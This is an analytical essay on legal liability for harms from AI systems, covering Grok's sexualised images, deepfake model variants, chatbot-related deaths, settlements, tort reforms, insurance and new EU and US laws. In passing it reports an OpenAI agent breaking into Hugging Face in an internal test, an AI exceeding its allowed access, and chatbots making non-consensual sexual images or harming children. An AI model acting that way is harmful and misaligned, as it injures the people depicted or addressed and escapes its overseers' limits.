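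The largest known case involves Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. In late December 2025 users began asking it to undress women and girls in photographs, and it often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and counted images of people in swimwear or underwear. It didn't see the users' requests, so its figure doesn't show how many images depicted real people who had not consented.

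Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York in January 2026, alleging that Grok kept making sexual pictures of her after she complained. xAI responded by suing her in Texas, where its terms of service require users to bring disputes. Another woman filed a proposed class action in California. In March, three teenagers from Tennessee sued over sexual images that someone allegedly made of them with another company's app, which ran on xAI's model.

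The week St. Clair sued, xAI said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. By then, regulators in several countries were investigating and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot, so governments probably influenced the change more than her suit did. If xAI's restriction works, it protects women who never sued.

Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse images or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Breaches of the AI Act's bans can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fines go to public authorities, so a victim who wants compensation still needs a claim under national law.

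In the US, the proposed NO FAKES Act would give everyone a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. Adults could license the right for up to ten years at a time, and platforms would have to remove unauthorised copies once notified and keep them from returning. The record labels, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, YouTube and OpenAI support the bill. EFF opposes it, partly because it expects platforms afraid of damages to filter out parody and commentary. That concern is reasonable, since YouTube's copyright filter, Content ID, already produces wrongful claims.

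The bill would also let a label sue over the voice of an artist it has under exclusive contract. That could help a singer who can't afford a lawyer, but it also gives the label another right to bargain over. For an ordinary person in a faked sexual picture, the useful part would be the takedown duty, but the Take It Down Act already imposes a similar one. Neither can stop someone from saving the picture before it is removed.

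### Nobody to sue

Unlike St. Clair, many victims can't name a company that can pay. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone can download the model, alter it and run it on their own computer. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins et al., 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image models adapted to depict particular individuals. Of these variants, 96% targeted women, and some could be made with only about 20 photographs of the person. Users had downloaded the variants nearly 15 million times. That count doesn't measure harm, because some users may have made nothing harmful while others could make any number of pictures from one download.

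A woman harmed this way could sue several parties, but each is a poor defendant. The person who made the picture is often anonymous or has no money. The person who adapted the model may be in another country. The site that hosted it can claim Section 230 protection for files its users uploaded. The original developer can argue that someone else altered its product after release. Even if the developer loses in court, it can't repair the copies people have already downloaded.

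Commercial "nudify" apps are easier to identify but still hard to reach through the courts. In October 2025 a New Jersey teenager sued the company behind one of them, ClothOff, over a fake nude that a classmate had allegedly made. The company is registered in the British Virgin Islands, and her lawyers believe that people in Belarus run it. San Francisco's city attorney has had more success since suing the operators of 16 such sites in 2024. By mid-2025 ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000. However, the sites' customers could switch to another app, and the money went to the city.

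A company can also disappear after the harm. Character.AI asked the bankruptcy court to let it sell its business free of old claims. After such a sale, a family that discovers next year why its child died would have to seek compensation from Google, the company's founders or whatever is left of the sale price.

### What the next family does not learn

Confidential settlements reduce later victims' chances of compensation, and the first family may be paid for its silence. Suppose a chatbot maker expects ten more claims, each worth $5 million if the family wins. If the first settlement is public, other families learn that such claims are worth bringing and what evidence matters, and each one's chance of recovering rises from 10% to 20%. That would cost the company an expected 10 × 0.1 × $5 million, or $5 million. It would therefore pay the first family up to $5 million extra for silence, and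 the later families would lose $5 million in expected compensation. In *Hush Money* (1999), the economists Daughety and Reinganum analyse such bargains and describe the first claimant as able to charge for keeping quiet.

Secrecy also weakens the developer's reason to take care. In the earlier injury example, safeguards paid for themselves only if victims received compensation in more than a third of cases, and a company that can buy silence may keep the share below that. But parents may not want their child's last conversations published, and a company may settle sooner, and for more, if nobody else can see the amount. A settlement could protect the family's privacy and still disclose the alleged defect and any promised change to the product.

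### How much of this anyone has measured

| Loss | Best available figure | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Authors left off the Anthropic list | About $3,150 a title, the amount listed owners receive | An actual payment, but it doesn't measure what the copying cost them |
| Diluted streaming income | 1–3% of plays, mostly fraudulent and unpaid | Deezer's own data, from a service that limits AI songs |
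| Session musicians' share of the AI deals | None | The union's reading of its contract; the deals are secret |
| Creators' future income | Nearly 25% at risk by 2028, or up to €4 billion | A forecast for CISAC, the global body for authors' societies, which has an interest in the answer |
| Sexual images made with Grok | About three million in 11 days | A campaign group's sample, with consent unknown |
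| Later victims of chatbots | None | Economic reasoning |

The forecast for creators is the figure that most needs checking, because it is much larger than the dilution Deezer has observed. The two figures don't contradict each other, though, because the forecast covers lost commissions as well as streaming.

### Would these people be better off without the deals?

Defenders of licensing can fairly reply that the deals didn't create most of these losses. If the labels had kept fighting Suno, people would still have generated songs in the meantime, and if Suno had won on fair use, no musician would have received anything. Without a class settlement, most of the authors Anthropic paid would have got nothing.

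The earlier licensing example shows how far the reply holds. In that example, session musicians outside the deal lose $40 million a year, and a court victory for the owner would stop a third of the use. With an even chance of winning, a lawsuit would save the musicians 0.5 × ⅓ × 40, or about $6.7 million on average, and a settlement gives up that saving. The developer and the owner gain about $13.7 million by settling, mostly in saved legal costs, so the deal is still $7 million better than the lawsuit after counting the musicians. But the musicians are worse off, and nothing obliges the developer and the owner to compensate them.

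Real deals can treat outsiders better than this one does. Suno's promise to retire its old models and limit downloads helps some musicians who signed nothing. Gains to users also count, and Suno had more than two million paying subscribers by February 2026. But a settlement can also deprive outsiders of a public ruling they could have used.

The reply is much weaker for sexual images and deaths. No licence fee offsets those losses, and a victim who can't find a solvent defendant gets no settlement either.

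## Which liability rules would reward safer design rather than payment?

A liability rule rewards safer design if it makes a dangerous product more expensive to keep on the market or a safer one cheaper to build. Some of the reforms lawyers and economists have proposed for AI would do this, while others would mainly make licenses easier to buy. Experience with medicine, aircraft and cigarettes suggests that liability alone changes products less than its supporters hope.

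### Negligence or strict liability

According to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), negligence is the only kind of injury liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the US. No state court has clearly settled whether software is a product. Someone suing for negligence has to show what the developer should have done differently, usually without knowing how the model was built.

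Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants strict liability instead. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which already carry strict liability. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, reaches a similar conclusion because developers admit they don't know what their models can do.

Strict liability gives a developer a reason to look for precautions that no court would have thought to require. Because the developer pays for all the harm, it has to work out for itself whether another month of testing is worthwhile, which a jury can't easily judge afterward.

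Ramakrishnan's main objection is that developers collect only part of the benefit their models create. Suppose a model that finds security flaws is worth $100 million to society, of which the developer earns $20 million. Criminals also use it to do $30 million of damage, however careful the developer is. Under strict liability for misuse, the developer would lose $10 million by releasing the model, so it would not release it, and society would miss out on a net benefit of $70 million. Under negligence, releasing the model is reasonable because the benefits outweigh the harm, so the developer owes nothing.

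Supporters of strict liability could answer that governments can subsidise useful tools and victims shouldn't have to. The objection is still hard to dismiss for tools with many defensive uses, but it is much weaker for a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide, because nobody benefits from that behaviour.

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the liability rule but make cases easier for victims to win. If a model did something plainly unacceptable, a jury could infer carelessness from that behavior without expert evidence. Ramakrishnan would also let people sue over some financial and emotional harm that negligence law now mostly doesn't cover, for example when an AI sales agent defrauds a customer or a chatbot has sexual conversations with a child. These changes would make victims more likely to recover their losses, and so make it more expensive for developers to leave obvious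 faults in place.

Negligence also covers conduct that product liability may not. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face was running in an internal test, and OpenAI hadn't sold it to anyone. Product liability would probably not apply, but a negligence claim could.

### Has liability made other products safer?

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that liability adds little where buyers avoid dangerous products and regulators already set standards. They rely on studies of three products:

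- Makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on liability claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986. The rate of fatal accidents kept falling, but more slowly than before.
- Makers of a childhood vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus faced about two lawsuits a year in 1978–80 and 217 a year in 1985–87. The vaccine stayed essentially the same.
- A statistical study of US road deaths between 1950 and 1988 found no detectable effect. Case studies by the same researcher suggested that lawsuits had hastened some improvements that would have come anyway.

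Polinsky and Shavell add that getting a dollar to a victim costs more than a dollar in legal fees, on average.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that the evidence is too thin to justify abolishing a whole body of law, and that markets and regulators would do no better under the same test. Lawsuits also uncover facts that journalists and regulators use, so pressure from markets and regulators might weaken without them. Aircraft and vaccines are unusual products because a plane has to stay in the air to be useful, and biology leaves vaccine makers few alternative designs. Goldberg and Zipursky cite interviews from 1983 in which executives of large firms said that liability influenced their designs more than regulation or reputation did, though the executives often couldn't tell from the lawsuits what to change.

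By Polinsky and Shavell's own reasoning, liability should do more for chatbots than for aircraft, because an aircraft buyer can check a model's accident record and a parent has no such record for a chatbot. No federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children, according to *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation. Polinsky and Shavell also accept that the case for liability is stronger when a company injures people who aren't its customers, since it loses no sales by doing so. That reasoning applies to the women whose faces appear in fake sexual images.

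Medicine provides the largest body of evidence. In 2020 Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of malpractice liability, most of which found no link between the risk of being sued and the quality of care. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link and five found limited evidence of one. But Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found that hospitals became less safe after five US states capped malpractice damages.

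Two features of malpractice law may explain the weak results. First, few victims make a claim. In a study of New York hospitals, fewer than two in 100 patients injured by negligence did so, whereas in the earlier injury example, care paid for itself only if victims recovered their losses in more than a third of cases. Second, malpractice insurance usually costs a careless doctor about as much as a careful one in the same specialty and area. A large AI developer bears more of its own losses, so lawsuits should affect it more, but its victims may be just as unlikely to claim.

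### Punitive damages for near misses

Even the richest developer could not pay the full damages for a large enough disaster. Noema gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes charging developers for that risk in advance. When a developer causes a smaller harm that it can pay for, the court would add punitive damages for the disaster that the same danger might have caused.

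Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a one-in-1,000 risk each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $50 million. The same weakness also creates a one-in-ten risk each year of a $10 million incident. To charge the developer for the missing $950 million, a court would set punitive damages for that incident at

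$950 million ÷ 0.1 = $9.5 billion.

Suppose a precaution costs $300 million a year and halves both risks. Without punitive damages, it saves the developer about $25 million a year, so the developer won't take it. Punitive damages raise the saving to about $500 million a year, which is more than the precaution costs.

The developer might instead prevent only the small incidents. If it could do that for $50 million, it would save about $950 million a year, but the disaster would be just as likely. Weil acknowledges this problem in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* and would base the award on how closely the small harm is linked to the large one. That makes sense in theory, but a court would have to estimate the link for a disaster that has never happened. Weil concedes that the scheme can't deter disasters that are unlikely to be preceded by smaller incidents.

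US constitutional law is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said punitive damages ten or more times the compensation will rarely be lawful, and the award in the example is 950 times. In 2007 the Court barred juries from punishing a company for injuries to people outside the case. An award for injuries nobody has suffered yet would be even harder to defend.

Ramakrishnan and two co-authors argued in 2024 that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability deals directly with the main problem, that developers create risks for other people. In an economic model by Chen and colleagues, making companies pay more than the actual harm for ordinary losses can stop them from giving products too much autonomy, but regulation can do better against extreme risks.

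The strongest argument for regulation is that liability can discourage developers from investigating and reporting dangers. Ramakrishnan calls liability "actively perverse" in some respects because this work creates evidence against the developer. A possible $9.5 billion award would give a developer a powerful reason to hide near misses. Courts can treat a failure to test as negligent, but the claimant then has to show what the tests would have found. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or independent experts to check developers' work before anyone is hurt.

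### Compulsory insurance

Weil's scheme would also require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models become more dangerous, according to an advertisement for a talk on it (Harvard College, 2026). Small companies that could never pay a large award would then pay for some of the risk in advance. An insurer that charged less for safer products would reward good design directly.

Anaesthesia shows how liability insurance can encourage safer practice. In 1985 American anaesthetists began studying insurers' files on past malpractice claims. Many of the deaths involved breathing problems that better monitoring could have caught. The profession adopted monitoring standards the following year, some insurers offered discounts to doctors who used the new equipment, and deaths and premiums fell. The equipment was improving anyway, so insurance can't explain all of the decline. Insurers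 also had thousands of similar accidents to learn from.

Insurers have few past AI cases to learn from, and some want to avoid the risk entirely. They particularly fear that one fault in a widely used model could cause thousands of losses at once. In November 2025 three large US insurers, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley, asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from certain policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusion. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the industry, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. But some specialist firms sell AI cover to companies whose systems pass the insurer's safety tests, which is closer to what Weil wants.

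If the law requires insurance that no insurer will sell, the requirement works as a ban. Congress faced this problem with nuclear power in 1957. It made operators buy the coverage that was available and capped their total liability, and it later made all operators share the cost of a major accident. A similar pool might give AI developers a reason to watch one another's safety. But a cap brings back the problem that Weil wants to solve, because operators have no financial reason to prevent harm above the cap.

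### Who pays when jurors blame the machine?

When an AI system causes harm, several parties may share the fault, and some may have no money. Under joint liability, the victim can collect the full award from any defendant at fault, who can then try to recover a share from the others. Many US states instead make each defendant pay only its own share, at least in some cases.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, tested how jurors might divide fault. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. The mock jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. Of the 190 whose answers passed an attention check in both cases, 69 (36%) blamed the AI in at least one case.

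The researchers then explained that an AI system can't legally be at fault and asked the participants to divide the fault again. The AI had received some blame in 97 judgments, and in 71 of them (73%), at least part of its share moved to the victim or the user instead of the company. Some of this was rescaling, since everyone's share has to grow when one party drops out. After allowing for that, blame still shifted in 26 of 95 judgments (27%).

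One participant in the manuscript case moved the shares as follows. The dollar figures assume a loss of $100,000.

| | Share with the AI included | Share without the AI | What each would pay if liable only for its own share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 10% | 25% | Loses $25,000 of the award |
| Company | 40% | 30% | $30,000 |
| User | 35% | 45% | $45,000 |
| AI system | 15% | – | – |

The company owes $30,000, which is all the victim gets if the user has no money. It would owe $55,000 if it had taken on the AI's whole share. Under joint liability, the victim could collect $75,000 from the company. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care.

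Such a rule would make carelessness more expensive for companies that supply AI to scammers or people without assets. But a company with 1% of the fault might have to pay almost everything, which could discourage useful products. Limiting the rule to careless companies would partly address this problem. Jurors might also change their findings to avoid a harsh result, but in an online experiment, participants who saw how the rules affected payments rarely changed a finding enough to trigger or avoid full liability. The experiment used short written cases, so it is only a rough guide to how real jurors behave after hearing evidence and arguing with one another.

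### A design test or a collective licence for copyright

In 2007 the copyright scholars Peter Menell and David Nimmer proposed replacing the Betamax rule with a test from product liability. A court would ask whether the maker could have chosen a reasonable alternative design that reduced infringement without making the product much less useful. A court could also ask whether an AI developer looked for copied output, filtered it, cut off repeat infringers or let outside researchers examine the model.

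A design test would remove much of the reward for giving up control, which file-sharing companies had exploited. An AI developer that lets people download its model has less control over them, and so a lower risk of vicarious liability. The test would require the developer to justify giving up that control. If it had installed a good filter, it would owe nothing for the copying that slipped through, so it would have less need to buy licences for protection.

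The test wouldn't help a developer accused of copying during training, and after *Cox v. Sony*, Congress would probably have to pass a law to apply it to contributory liability. Judges might also expect too much of a small developer, or blame it for lacking a filter that nobody had invented when it released the model. In product liability cases, courts deal with this by asking what was feasible at the time and at what cost. The main drawback for safety is that a developer could pass the test by protecting only copyright owners.

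Collective licensing, which GEMA already offers for songs, would move developers towards payment rather than safer design. It could be voluntary, or a law could force owners to accept a set fee. Samuelson (2025), in *Generative AI*, doubts that collective licensing is practical for AI training, partly because few fields outside music have organisations to collect the money. If a levy raised $1 billion a year for 100 million people, each would get $10 a year, before deducting the cost of finding them.

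Similar schemes have a poor record in the US. In 1992 Congress put a levy on digital audio recorders to compensate the music industry for home copying. Computer makers got hard drives excluded, and people then copied music with computers. A judge also rejected a settlement that would have let Google sell access to millions of scanned books and give 63% of the revenue to copyright owners. Samuelson shares EFF's concern that compulsory licences would protect the largest AI companies from new rivals.

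A compulsory licence could pay small creators whom private deals leave out, which would be fairer, but it wouldn't make the products safer. It would also remove the threat of an injunction, which gave Universal and Warner some of the leverage to get download limits from Udio and Suno. Congress could attach conditions to the licence, such as watermarks on generated songs. It did something similar for internet radio, where stations qualify for a compulsory licence only if they limit how often they play the same artist. But that condition protects record sales, and copyright owners would probably ask for conditions on AI companies that do the same.

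### What the tobacco settlement changed

In November 1998 the four largest US cigarette makers settled with 46 states that had sued over the cost of treating smokers. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to keep paying after that. Cigarettes remained as dangerous as before. The two largest companies raised their prices by 45 cents a pack on the day of the agreement, so smokers bore much of the cost.

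The higher price reduced smoking somewhat. Economists usually estimate that a 10% price rise cuts smoking by about 4%. The settlement also banned cartoon characters in cigarette advertising, most outdoor advertising and branded clothing. It made the companies publish millions of internal documents and paid for a national campaign against youth smoking. The share of high school students who smoked fell from 36% in 1997 to 22% in 2003, and researchers credited the campaign with about a fifth of the decline between 1999 and 2002. States were also raising cigarette taxes, so it is hard to say how much the settlement as a whole contributed.

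The money gave the states an interest in the companies' survival, because the annual payments rise and fall with cigarette sales and some states borrowed against future payments. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about light cigarettes. The company said the $12 billion bond it needed for an appeal might bankrupt it. More than 30 states, which had sued the industry a few years earlier, supported its request for a smaller bond.

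The settlement suggests that the conditions matter more than the amount. A payment tied to use can discourage use, as it did with cigarettes, but it also makes the recipient dependent on the product. Meta's settlement with the states avoids this dependence because the guaranteed payments are fixed. Record labels that earn a fee on each generated song would depend on the product much as states that receive tobacco settlement money depend on cigarette sales.

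Laws can also limit secret settlements. A 1990 Florida law voids agreements that hide a public danger, yet the settlement in Megan Garcia's case, which was in federal court in Florida, is confidential. A stronger rule could require judges to publish the alleged defect and any promised changes before closing a case that involves a death. Companies might then settle less often, and some families would wait longer for money, though keeping the amount private would limit these effects.

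### What the new laws do

The EU has gone furthest towards strict liability. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, harm and a causal link, but doesn't need to prove carelessness. Several features favour safer design:

- A court can order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.
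- The company remains responsible for faults it could fix with an update.
- A product isn't defective merely because a better one later appears, so a developer can release a safer model without condemning the old one.
- Companies can't avoid liability through their terms of service.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and lost data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or harm to reputation, and it exempts free, open-source software developed outside a business. A company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect when it released the product, although countries may remove that defence in some cases. The defence could matter a lot for AI, because developers often discover what a model can do only after releasing it.

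US law is more fragmented, as the table shows. Yao (2026) points out in *Acting with AI* that California's laws don't settle how to divide responsibility for an AI agent's actions among the user, the developer and the system's design.

| Law or bill | What it does | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Companion chatbots must have a published procedure for users who mention suicide and must remind children every three hours to take a break | Anyone injured by a violation, for $1,000 per violation or actual damages if higher |
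| New York's companion chatbot law, in force since November 2025 | Similar rules on suicide and reminders | The attorney general, for up to $15,000 a day |
| California's AB 316, in force since January 2026 | Stops defendants from avoiding liability by saying that the AI acted on its own | Anyone with a claim under existing law |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | The attorney general |
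| Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions | Divides fault for discrimination between the AI's developer and the company using it | People with discrimination claims |
| AI-LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill | Would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers | Injured people and governments |
| RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill | Would protect developers from some claims over AI that professionals use, if they publish details of how it works | Developers, as a defence |

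SB 243 gives injured users something like the fixed sums in copyright law. If a company failed to give 50,000 children the required reminders and each could show an injury, it would owe at least $50 million. But it may be hard to show that a missing reminder caused an injury. The duties are specific and cheap to meet, so companies will probably comply. It is less clear whether a reminder every three hours helps a child who has become dependent on a chatbot.

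Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to impose a broader duty to prevent foreseeable harm to children, and to make companies test for such harm and publish the results. In October 2026 the non-profit Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT's version for teenagers an "unacceptable risk", partly because it didn't reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a helpline. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that compulsory testing would probably have caught this failure before release. Compulsory testing would also address Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages developers from looking for dangers, because they would have to look.

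The RISE Act would protect developers from lawsuits in return for disclosure. This would encourage openness but weaken their financial reason to fix the faults they disclose. A law could avoid this problem by requiring developers to publish test results while keeping them liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.
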